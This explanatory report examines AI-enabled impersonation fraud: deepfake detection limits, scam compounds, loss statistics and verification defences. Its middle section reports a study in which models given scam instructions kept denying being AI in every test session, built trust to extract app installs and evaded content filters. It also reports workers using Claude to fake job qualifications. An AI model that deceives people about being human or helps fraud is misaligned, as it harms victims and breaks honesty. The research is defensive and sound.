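Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained a detector on fakes from three voice-cloning programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new fakes from the same programs but 24.84% on fakes from eight other systems. The second test used only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is too large to be sampling error. Background noise raised the rate to 16.24%, and adding noise to the training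 data lowered it to 2.55%. Developers can prepare a detector for noise because they know roughly what noise sounds like, but they can't collect training examples from a generator that doesn't exist yet.

Detection software can also do badly on older fakes if they are unfamiliar to it. One detector in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) had an equal error rate of 0.03% on a collection of English recordings but 31.94% on Mandarin ones from 2022. The change of language may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since Hong and colleagues' detector had error rates below 5% when it went from Mandarin to English.

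Hong and colleagues also tested voiceprint software, which compares a caller's voice with a stored recording of a particular person. They set it to accept only one in 10,000 impostors speaking in their natural voices, but it accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of clones from the three programs. The software's error rate on natural voices therefore doesn't show how well it will reject imitations.

Researchers often measure video detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random genuine clip. An AUC of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of altered faces. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on another collection of that type, but only between 44% and 70% on five-second clips of people speaking that seven recent generators had made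 from scratch. The best detector, set to misjudge real and fake clips at equal rates, would be right about 64% of the time. People did about as well, recognising 76% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes.

Detectors also did worse on new footage of crises. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* reports that seven detectors with AUCs of 68% to 99% on public tests averaged between 44% and 57% on the new clips. A group of multimodal models with special training caught 46% of the fakes at first, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the clips on social media. This matters for the video of the minister, which most viewers would see only after many people had shared it.

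These were mostly research detectors, and a company that updates its product every month may do better. Still, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024.

Detection may be easier when the software is personalised to the person the video is supposed to show. One such detector, in *ExposeAnyone* (2026), had an average AUC of 94.4% on clips from Sora 2, where earlier detectors failed. The test covered only three people, all public figures. This approach might help check a video of a minister, who appears in plenty of genuine footage, but it would be little use for a stranger.

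### False accusations

A low rate of false alarms in one setting may not carry over to another. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested publicly available text detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages as AI. Detectors that the researchers calibrated on human Kazakh writing wrongly flagged only about 1%, but they missed much of the AI text.

Repeated testing also adds to the risk. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on university application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, so almost any flag was a mistake. Both detectors made very few mistakes when only a firm "AI" verdict counted. Counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts too made GPTZero's false alarms about ten times as common. Applicants usually submit several essays, and each is another chance of a false accusation. If a detector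 wrongly flags 0.5% of essays, an honest applicant who submits four has about a 2% chance of at least one flag. Retries help a program pass a CAPTCHA for the same reason.

Even an accurate detector, like a human listener, raises mostly false alarms if fakes are rare enough. Suppose that one phone call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice and that a detector correctly classifies 94.5% of both fake and genuine calls. Müller and Choong's software reached that overall accuracy in their listening game. Out of a million calls, 1,000 are fake and the detector catches 945 of them. But it also flags 54,945 of the 999,000 genuine calls, or 5.5%. Only 945 of its 55,890 alarms, about 1.7%, are correct.

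The detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 genuine calls for even half of its alarms to be correct. The best text detectors seem to achieve this on long English documents. With a 97% catch rate and one false alarm per 10,000 genuine documents, about nine in ten alarms would be correct at the same proportion of fakes. That false-alarm rate is imprecise, though, because it is based on a single mistake among 9,687 texts. No detector yet performs comparably on phone calls from an unfamiliar voice generator.

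An alarm that is right 1.7% of the time can still be useful if acting on a false alarm does little harm. The mother's call would be about 17 times as likely to be fake as it was before the alarm, so she would have good reason to hang up and ring her daughter's usual number. Ignoring the call altogether would be a mistake, because the caller would still almost certainly be her daughter.

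## How does impersonation become fraud, and how large are the losses?

Impersonation becomes fraud when someone acts on the false identity by sending money, giving up a password or hiring the impostor. Most people who get a fraudulent call don't fall for it, so a fraudster has to make many attempts for each success, and which targets are profitable depends on the cost of each attempt. If one call in 500 brings in $6,000, for example, the average is $12 a call. The scheme loses money if the fraudster spends $20 per call to study a family and find someone who can play the daughter. If software can study the family and imitate the daughter for $2, the scheme earns an average of $10 a call, even if it fools no larger share of people.

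Where AI saves an impostor money depends on whether the impostor invents a person or copies one. An invented person, such as a rich suitor or a promising job applicant, is a stranger to the victim, so the impostor spends most of the work building trust. The victim already trusts a copied person, such as a daughter or a chief executive. The impostor then needs a good likeness and some knowledge of the victim, and has to get the money before the victim reaches the real person.

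### Invented suitors

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger courts or befriends the victim by text for weeks and then recommends a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) investigated the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run these scams. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 people in higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

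The insiders said that workers send "wrong number" texts and dating-app messages in bulk, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They chat with the rest every day, following scripts and playing a character. One worker played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about that work. Once a victim trusts the character, a senior colleague takes over and steers the victim to a fake trading site, which shows invented profits and often pays out small withdrawals at first. One worker had heard that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200.

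In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled the first contact and the daily chats. Gressel and colleagues treat this as the share of scam labour that is scripted conversation, which language models could readily take over. They checked the staffing with the division's personnel department, but one division can't establish the figure for an industry in which they identified more than 500 suspected sites. The general pattern is better supported, because insiders across the study said senior specialists handled only the final stage.

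The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that said that staff used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to draft replies to victims' messages, make their own drafts sound more upper-class, and translate chats into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. Face-swapping software was also routine in short video calls meant to convince victims that the character was real. Attempts to automate more of the work, such as having one worker run several AI-drafted chats at once, were less common.

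None of the insiders reported that AI was running the whole trust-building stage, mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. AI was therefore reducing the syndicates' need for skilled workers, such as translators and fluent writers, more than it was replacing the people typing the messages. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. That seems likely, although a syndicate that pays its workers almost nothing has less reason to automate quickly than an ordinary business.

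### A week with an AI partner

To test whether a model could build the trust itself, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI, for at least 15 minutes a day each. The participants believed that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

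Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the AI partner's messages, and other software made them seem to come from a person. This software broke long replies into short bursts, added typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. It also gave the model a daily summary of the earlier chats and could restart the conversation if a participant went quiet. The AI once forgot a participant's name, but participants readily accepted excuses such as having a forgetful day.

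On questionnaires at the end of the week, participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages mean that about ten people installed the app when the AI asked and four when the human asked. Because the same 22 people received both requests, the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives about a 3% probability of a gap this large by chance. If one of the four refused the AI, the probability rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

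The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, and gave different reasons for them. Some participants may have preferred the productivity tool. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

The human partners were recruits from the lead author's university, not real scammers. They had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat of violence, would probably do better, which would narrow the AI's lead. The AI's attentiveness may also explain part of that lead, since participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. A syndicate would benefit from this too, because a model can answer hundreds of victims promptly.

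The sample was small and came mostly from a university community, and the participants had agreed to chat, whereas most people ignore a stranger's text. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false character for a week and win at least as much trust as a novice human, but it doesn't show how much money an AI would extract.

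After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that the clues were visible throughout but participants had no reason to look for them. One participant did ask the partner whether he was using AI, but believed him when he replied that he was typing between work projects.

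The researchers tested such denials separately. They gave the scam instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model whether it was an AI in five ways, 20 times each. One version appealed to the model by saying that deceiving people is unethical. The models kept pretending to be human in all 300 sessions. Because the instructions had told them to hide that they were AI, the test measured whether a scammer can stop a model from disclosing this by adding a sentence to its instructions, not whether models lie about it unprompted. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

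Software that screens conversations for harmful content did hardly better. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but only 2% of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. Tax scammers make threats, while romance-baiting is friendly talk until the request for money, which may come from a human on another account. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, but for the wrong reasons, such as labeling an affectionate tease as harassment.

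### Invented job applicants

An employer who hires remotely may never meet the new employee. North Korean workers have taken advantage of this to earn money for their government, which international sanctions cut off from most legal trade. They often apply under a real American's name, but the employer doesn't know that person, so the deception works the same way it would with an invented identity.

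In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. According to prosecutors, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. The employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that workers overseas could log in and appear to be in the United States.

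That scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, so most of it predates ChatGPT. It needed workers who could write software and hold a conversation in English. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described North Korean workers who used Claude to invent work histories, pass coding tests and then do the job. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. AI can thus replace years of training, so a government has more people it can send into such jobs.

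Video interviews are an obvious place to catch fake workers. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which analyses complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes applicants whose lips don't quite match their voice, or whose coughs don't match the video. It puts the losses from employment scams involving AI at almost $13 million. That figure is a poor measure of losses to fake workers, because the FBI defines employment fraud as a case in which somebody believes they have a real job and loses money. Most of the victims are therefore probably job seekers.

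An employer might not record a loss, since the fake employee may do the work. The harm often comes later, through stolen data or extortion. The FBI notes that fake applicants generally seem to want access to private networks. It published warnings about North Korean workers in January and July 2025, and the January warning was specifically about extortion with stolen data.

### Copied relatives, executives and officials

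In June 2026 an Ontario man lost $6,000 to a caller who, he said, sounded exactly like his son (Foran, 2026, *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam*). Two months later a woman in the same province lost more than $12,000 to someone she took for her brother (Foran, 2026, *‘It sounded like my brother’*). Resemblance alone does not prove that software made either voice, because the distress call is an old scam and a stranger sobbing on a bad line can pass for a relative. Cloning removes the need for an actor and makes it practical to imitate a particular son's voice rather than rely on any young man's.

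The best-known theft using deepfaked faces took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam until joining a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

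Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public footage, and that the figures on the screen gave orders without really conversing, so the fraudsters did not need technology that could answer difficult questions. This seemed normal in a meeting where senior people talked and a junior employee listened, and the secrecy gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone else.

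Impersonating officials can serve purposes other than theft. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that somebody had used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, probably to get information or access to their accounts. The FBI warned about impersonation of senior US officials in May 2025 and again in December. That December it also warned about criminals who alter photos of people to fake proof that they have been kidnapped.

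Fraudsters may also use a copied face to fool a lender's software instead of an acquaintance. In August 2023 Hong Kong police broke up a syndicate that they suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping to apply for online loans. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* puts the amount involved at HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup theft.

Many investment scams attract victims with a fake video of a celebrity, then use an invented adviser to keep up the conversation. This suits fraudsters because one video can reach millions of people, which spreads out the cost of making it.

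AI can aid impersonation even when the caller is a person using their own voice. Toronto Police Service's *Toronto Police Mark Fraud Prevention Month and Raise Awareness of AI-enabled Scams* describes criminals who use AI to gather details about a target from social media, phishing and data breaches. A caller who knows the victim's bank and the last four digits of their card sounds like the bank. The victim would have no way to tell that AI was involved.

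### What the FBI counted

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it also counted the complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of these (2.2% of all complaints), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The table shows the types of fraud most closely related to impersonation.

| Type of complaint | All complaints | Mentioning AI | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
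|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649 million | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047 million | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Tech support | 47,794 | 574 | $2,135 million | $19 million (0.9%) |
| Romance and confidence | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million (0.9%) |
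| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | $363 million | $13 million (3.5%) |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20,877 million | $893 million (4.3%) |

Business email compromise covers false payment orders to companies, including those from someone impersonating an executive. The Arup theft alone was almost as large as a year of American losses in that category from complaints that mentioned AI. The romance and confidence category includes distress calls from supposed relatives. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls, less than 1% of the AI total, although the calls get much attention.

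The average complaint mentioning AI involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which involve far larger losses than other complaints, make up 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal.

The breakdown is also incomplete. Each complaint has only one crime type, but the types listed for AI add up to 13,496 complaints, leaving out about 40% of the total. The missing complaints account for about $95 million, a smaller share of the losses.

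A larger problem is that a complaint counts as AI-related only if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the label depends on what the victim knew and chose to write. Someone who spent two months chatting with a language model they believed was a person would have no reason to mention AI, and neither would a company that paid a bill because of a well-written email.

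The same rule can include cases where AI played no part. A fraudster may promise to double a victim's money with an "AI trading robot" that is only a web page showing invented profits. A victim may also mistake a human caller's voice for an AI voice clone. Investment complaints account for 71% of the AI losses, so fraudsters' false claims about using AI could inflate the total considerably. Measuring the effect would require reading the complaints.

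PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* concludes that the figure almost certainly understates AI's role. That is probably right if AI's role includes translation and drafting, which victims can't see and which the insiders in the romance-baiting study described as routine. The FBI's argument for an undercount is weaker. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and the FBI infers from this gap that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap could also exist because most of those scams did not use AI.

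### Other estimates

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled crime cost $6.3 billion in 2025. It multiplies the FBI's figure of $893 million by 7.1 to account for unreported losses, because a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. It describes the estimate as conservative, since some studies put the reporting rate at 4% to 5%, which would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25.

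The multiplication assumes that unreported frauds are as large on average as reported ones. That may be far from true, since people have more reason to report a large loss. If 1,000 people lose $100 each and 10% report it, while 100 people lose $10,000 each and half report it, then about 14% of victims have reported, and their losses total $510,000. The multiplication would put total losses at $3.6 million, but the true total is $1.1 million.

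There is also an error in the other direction, because a victim who went only to the local police would count as having reported in the survey but would not appear in the FBI's data. Nor can a multiplier correct for cases wrongly labeled as AI-enabled, since it scales them up along with the real ones. The $6.3 billion is therefore better treated as an illustration of how much may go unreported than as a measurement. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), confusingly says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", although the $148 billion already includes it.

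British data show faster growth from a much smaller base. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, reports in which victims named AI as a factor rose from 193 to 956 in a year, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends* (September 2026). Investment fraud was again the largest category and often used fake videos of public figures. These figures also depend on victims' own accounts, so growing public awareness of AI could account for part of the fivefold rise in reports.

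Toronto police count fraud by type and do not count mentions of AI. In CP24's *Scams using AI took off like a rocket over past six months* (2026), Detective David Coffey said his unit began to feel AI's impact around the middle of 2025. According to the Toronto Police Service, losses from confidence scams rose from about C$35 million in 2024 to nearly C$50 million in 2025. Including identity theft and similar offences, losses rose from about C$41 million to C$98 million. Most of that second increase came from the added offences, whose losses grew from roughly C$6 million to C$48 million. A few very large cases or a change in how officers classify reports could produce such a jump.

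By late October 2026, Toronto police had received about 17,000 fraud reports for the year, slightly more than the 16,743 that Fanfair's *Protect Yourself From Fraud* gives for all of 2024. Talbot's *'It's very effective'* (2026) reported that one in six involved impostors posing as legitimate organisations, and that losses had passed C$50 million by the middle of the month. The one-in-six figure covers impersonation with or without AI. Two days later, the summary of Blake's *Toronto Police Warn AI Scams Now Impersonate Banks and Telcos* (2026) described the same share as "AI-aided", although the article itself reported it correctly. Errors like this can produce figures for AI fraud that nobody has measured.

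By contrast, a government paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) reports no deepfake scams from January to May 2026, and losses from technology crime 17.1% lower than in the same months of 2025. Police could have missed some deepfake scams, because a cloned voice on the phone usually leaves them nothing to examine. Earlier estimates for Hong Kong also differed widely. In a June 2024 question in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year. The security chief replied that the city had seen three deepfake video scams since 2023, The Standard reported.

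### Fraud that AI caused

Even perfect labels would show only how often fraudsters use AI, not how much fraud AI causes. Suppose a scam compound approaches 1,000 people and would defraud ten of them without AI, but defrauds twelve when it uses AI to polish its messages. All twelve frauds used AI, but AI caused only two of them, because ten of the victims would have lost their money anyway. Coffey similarly says in Fanfair's *Be Aware of AI-Powered Fraud* that AI makes existing scams more convincing but doesn't create entirely new ones.

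Comparing losses before and after fraudsters adopted AI can't isolate its effect, because much else changes at the same time. Toronto's losses rose in 2025, but total fraud losses in Hong Kong fell by 11.3% that year, to HK$8.1 billion, according to *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* by ADCC, the Hong Kong police's anti-fraud centre. Criminals in both cities could use much the same software, and ADCC notes that Hong Kong police had stepped up their efforts. Yet Hong Kong's losses from technology crime, a narrower category, were up 18% in the first seven months of 2025, as Kong reported in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses*. Police attributed this increase to criminals using AI to find wealthier targets.

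The Consumer Federation of America calculates from FBI data that American losses from government impersonation grew by 97% in 2025. Losses from business email compromise grew by 10%, although copied voices and faces would seem most useful there. Less than 1% of complaints of either kind mentioned AI. AI may have contributed to the rise in government impersonation losses, but we can't tell from these data.

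Records from inside the scam operations would be more informative. If a syndicate gave AI tools to some teams before others, investigators with its seized files could compare how many victims each team defrauded. Police could also check whether a group's income fell after an AI company banned its accounts.

Researchers could also compare countries by language. Scammers once needed fluent speakers to work in Portuguese or Italian, and the insiders in the romance-baiting study now use ChatGPT for both. If AI translation increases fraud, losses should have risen more after 2023 in countries whose languages few scammers spoke than in those whose languages they already knew. Researchers would have to allow for differences in wealth, banking rules and policing, but they would not need victims to recognise that AI was involved.

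## What do meeting in person and calling back establish?

An impostor can use software to alter anything they show a victim over the internet, but not what the victim sees in person. In 2024, Adler and colleagues based their case for personhood credentials on two things that AI can't do: pass for a person offline, and break modern cryptography. Robots have improved since then, but they still can't pass for a customer at a bank counter.

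Meetings also take up a person's time. A thousand one-hour meetings take a thousand hours plus travel, and they carry a risk of arrest. Better software doesn't reduce the time or the risk.

Meeting a stranger in person proves, by itself, only that the stranger is human. Confirming the stranger's name requires a document, which may be forged, or the word of someone who already knows them. The stranger may also be standing in for someone else. For example, a fraudster who wants a remote programming job can pay a local person to attend the interview and then do the work from abroad. The employer would still have to check that the person who attended the interview is the one who logs in to work.

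Coercion is harder to spot because the person's identity is genuine. If a man waiting outside in a car is forcing a woman to withdraw her savings, she can still show the bank her own face and passport. Checking someone's identity also doesn't show whether they are honest. A builder can meet a customer, show a genuine driving licence and disappear with the deposit, although the customer will know whom to sue.

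### An urgent payment request

Suppose an accountant gets a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the company's finance chief. The caller wants $400,000 sent to a new supplier within the hour and asks the accountant to keep the payment secret, much as the callers did in the Arup theft in Hong Kong. The accountant could stay on the call and look for signs of a fake, call the finance chief back, ask the caller for a word that the accountant and the finance chief agreed on earlier, or get a colleague to approve the payment too.

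Staying on the call can expose a recording or a crude live fake. The accountant can ask an unexpected question, or ask the caller to pass a hand in front of their face, which some face-swapping software handles badly. But this test gets weaker as the software improves, and the caller can blame a frozen picture on the hotel's wifi. A scene can also be fake without any AI. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* reports that police in Eswatini seized a realistic replica of a Brazilian police station, with uniforms and signs. Scammers had used it to pose as Brazil's federal police on video calls, so someone who searched those calls for digital flaws could have found none.

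A call-back works however good the fake is. Suppose an accountant gets a video call that appears to come from the finance chief. The accountant hangs up and dials the finance chief's number that the company already had on file. Even an impostor with a perfect copy of the finance chief's face would also need control of the finance chief's phone. The accountant shouldn't use a number the caller supplies, because it may lead back to the impostor.

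Determined criminals can sometimes get around this. They may persuade a phone company to move the finance chief's number to their own SIM card. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) advise identity services to check for recent transfers of this kind. Criminals can also sometimes keep a line open after the victim hangs up, so that the victim's next call reaches them again. Friends Against Scams, a National Trading Standards campaign in Britain, therefore suggests calling back from a different phone. A more ordinary failure is that the finance chief doesn't answer and the accountant, with the deadline approaching, pays anyway, so the company needs a rule that unconfirmed payments wait.

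Call-backs cost little compared with the losses they can prevent. If the company makes 500 a year, each takes two minutes, and the accountant's time costs $60 an hour, the total is $1,000 a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one $400,000 theft every 400 years. Delays to genuine payments would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

A pre-agreed word stops an impostor who has copied a face and voice from public footage, because the word isn't in the footage. It also works in some cases where a call-back doesn't, such as when a daughter has lost her phone and calls from a stranger's. But anyone who overhears the word can use it later. An impostor could also call the finance chief first, imitate the accountant, ask for the word, and repeat it to the real accountant. And a daughter in a panic may forget a word the family agreed on two years ago,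 leaving her mother to choose between ignoring the test and refusing to help her.

Asking a caller about a shared experience needs no preparation. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Questions about former addresses or bank loans are much weaker, because a thief may have bought the records that contain the answers. NIST forbids identity services from using such knowledge-based questions to verify anyone.

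All these checks test only whether the caller is the finance chief. They don't help if a fake supplier has deceived the real finance chief, or if the finance chief is stealing. A second approver may stop both kinds of fraud, and can also stop a dishonest accountant. Suppose an impostor can fool each of two employees 20% of the time. If they judge independently, the impostor fools both 4% of the time. If the second employee approves 80% of whatever the first has accepted, the impostor fools both 16% of the time. So the second approver should make a separate call instead of joining the same video meeting. Even a separate call won't help if the two employees are working together.

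For a payment this large, a call-back and an independent second approver seem the best combination. The agreed word is more useful within families, where there is usually no second approver and the caller may be away from their own phone.

### Official advice and whether people follow it

INTERPOL (2026) launched a campaign against deepfake scams in October 2026, with three short videos made with AI. The slogan is "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait." According to Cámara Ríos (2026), in *Palabra segura contra deepfakes*, the campaign recommends that families and close friends agree on a secret phrase or question for suspicious calls. In The North Africa Post's *INTERPOL Warns Against AI Deepfake Scams* (2026), Toshinobu Yasuhira, director of INTERPOL's Innovation Centre, says spelling mistakes and clumsy formatting are disappearing as warning signs. That is a good reason to teach people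 a routine instead of a list of flaws to look for.

The FBI has recommended a secret family word since December 2024. Friends Against Scams tells people to hang up and call back, and says a code word is "better still". I think calling back is better for most calls, because it requires no preparation and reveals nothing to a listener.

There is little evidence about how many people follow this advice. In a 2024 survey for Starling Bank, a British bank that promotes safe phrases, 46% of adults did not know that voice-cloning scams existed, and 8% said they would send the money even if the call seemed strange. Those answers suggest that many people would not think to check, but they don't show what people do during a real call. Fraud statistics don't show this either, because someone who calls back and discovers a scam has no loss to report. Companies could learn more by testing their own staff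 with fake payment requests, as many already do with phishing emails.

### Documents, selfies and synthetic cameras

A company can call its finance chief because it already has the number. A bank or government office that has never dealt with an applicant must rely on documents. NIST's guidelines, written for US federal agencies' online services, divide checking an applicant's identity into three steps. The service first collects enough information to identify the person the applicant claims to be. It then checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the documents belong to the applicant.

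NIST defines three levels of assurance. Applicants can reach the lower two from home, with or without an employee watching by video. The highest level requires a session with a trained employee at a site the service controls, and the service must record a biometric, such as a fingerprint or face image.

In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Software inspects the licence and compares the two faces. It also runs a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is facing a live person and not, say, a photograph or a mask. NIST sets these limits on errors:

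| Check | Fakes wrongly accepted | Genuine cases wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Document scan | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Face comparison | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 100 |
| Liveness check | Under 7% | No limit given |

The face comparison looks by far the strictest, but its limit applies to other people's ordinary faces, not to deliberate copies. Deliberately copied voices often fooled the voiceprint software that Hong and colleagues had set to the same limit.

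A forger can also avoid copying a face by making a licence with a stolen name and number but the forger's own photograph. The selfie matches the photograph, a live person is in front of the camera, and the name and number match official records. Only the document scan could then expose the forgery, and NIST allows it to miss one forgery in ten. The service must also send a notice to a postal address or phone number it has checked (at the lowest level, an email address will do). This may alert the real person, but only after the forger has passed.

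Honest applicants can fail too. At the maximum rates NIST allows, the document scan rejects 10% of them and the face comparison rejects 1% of the rest, so about 109 in 1,000 fail at least one check on their first try. Good products may reject far fewer.

Fraudsters can bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which software feeds a synthetic video into the identity check as though it came from the applicant's camera. NIST concludes that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to this in some way, and that liveness checks make it harder but don't stop every attack. Services must look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulated images. Employees on a live video call must also make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. In 2024, Adler and colleagues called for a review of how much confidence selfie checks deserve, and these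 requirements partly address that concern.

Injecting synthetic video is much harder at a controlled site, because the service owns the camera. NIST counts a session as "on-site attended" even when the employee appears on a screen at the service's kiosk. Controlling the equipment therefore matters more against synthetic video than having both people in the same room.

In person, staff can also feel a licence's raised lettering, look at it under ultraviolet light, and see who has come with the applicant. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of somebody who hands over identity documents to an attacker posing as an employer, and lists in-person checks among the defences against such deception. NIST requires staff to learn the signs of coercion and, at on-site sessions, to have a discreet way to report suspected fraud.

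It's less clear that staff would catch more forgeries than software. NIST requires inspectors to have training and annual assessments but sets no maximum error rate for them. Inspectors may also take bribes, so services must have controls against collusion. Checking the issuer's digital signature on a document protects against forgery better than a scan or an inspector does, and a service can do it remotely. A thief with somebody else's genuine passport would still pass the signature check.

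An in-person visit may require a day's travel for someone in a remote area and may be impossible for someone who can't leave home. At the lower two levels, a service can mail a code to an address it has confirmed. A code sent within the contiguous United States is valid for up to 21 days. Mailing codes deters large-scale fraud because criminals need access to each mailbox, but a relative living at the address could take the letter.

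NIST also recommends "trusted referees", trained staff who can make decisions, including by video, about applicants who can't complete the usual process, such as some disabled or homeless people. A service can also let another person vouch for an applicant if it has checked that person's identity at least as strictly as it would check the applicant's. These alternatives help people who would otherwise be excluded, but a fraudster could deceive the referee or the person vouching.

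### Interviews, exams and signatures

Some employers have gone back to meeting applicants. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would introduce at least one in-person round of interviews. That August, a recruitment firm in Dallas told the *Wall Street Journal* that requests for in-person interviews had risen from 5% in 2024 to 30%. One firm's figures are weak evidence about hiring in general. Employers were also worried about real applicants reading out answers from a chatbot, so the change doesn't reflect concern about false identities alone.

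ACCA, a global accountancy body based in Britain, introduced remote exams during the pandemic but stopped offering them in March 2026, apart from exceptional cases, because it could not keep up with cheating technology. An exam hall makes it harder to consult a chatbot, but only an identity check at the door can stop a candidate from sending someone else.

The evidence for a return to in-person signings is weaker. England and Wales let witnesses watch the signing of a will by video as a temporary measure during the pandemic. The measure expired in January 2024, but not because of deepfakes. Most US states now allow notaries to work by video.

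### Pseudonym parties

Meeting in person can also limit people to one account each without recording their names, which is what the operator of the illness forum needs. In *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed that groups hold "pseudonym parties" on the same day every year and give each person who attends one anonymous certificate. Everyone has exactly one body, whereas some people have several phone numbers or passports and others have none. A gathering also comes close to meeting two of Douceur's conditions for preventing Sybil attacks, that participants have nearly equal resources and that they are tested at the same time.

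In this first version, the certificate was a piece of paper with a login name and password. A hand stamp that took days to wear off kept people from collecting a second one. Holders could use the certificate to open one account on each participating site. The sites couldn't link one person's accounts to each other, but the organisers' server could. Dishonest organisers could also make extra certificates for themselves.

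Nine years later, Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Personhood*, set out a procedure to deal with both problems:

1. Before the party, each attendee generates a pair of keys.
2. The doors open for a set period. After that nobody may enter, though anyone may leave.
3. Attendees visit every organiser in turn. Each organiser records the attendee's public key and marks the attendee with an ink stamp.
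4. Attendees go into a second room and can't return to the first.
5. The organisers' servers sign and publish the list of public keys, along with a hash of the video that observers have made of the event.

Attendees can hide their faces, and no one asks for their names or measures their bodies, as iris enrolment does. If the video shows 200 people and the list has 230 keys, somebody has added 30 extra keys. Attendees need to trust only that at least one organiser and one server are honest, and they don't need to know which.

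When an attendee opens an account, their software makes a signature that proves their key is on the list without revealing which key it is. The signature produces a tag that is always the same for that attendee on that site, so the site can detect and refuse a second account.

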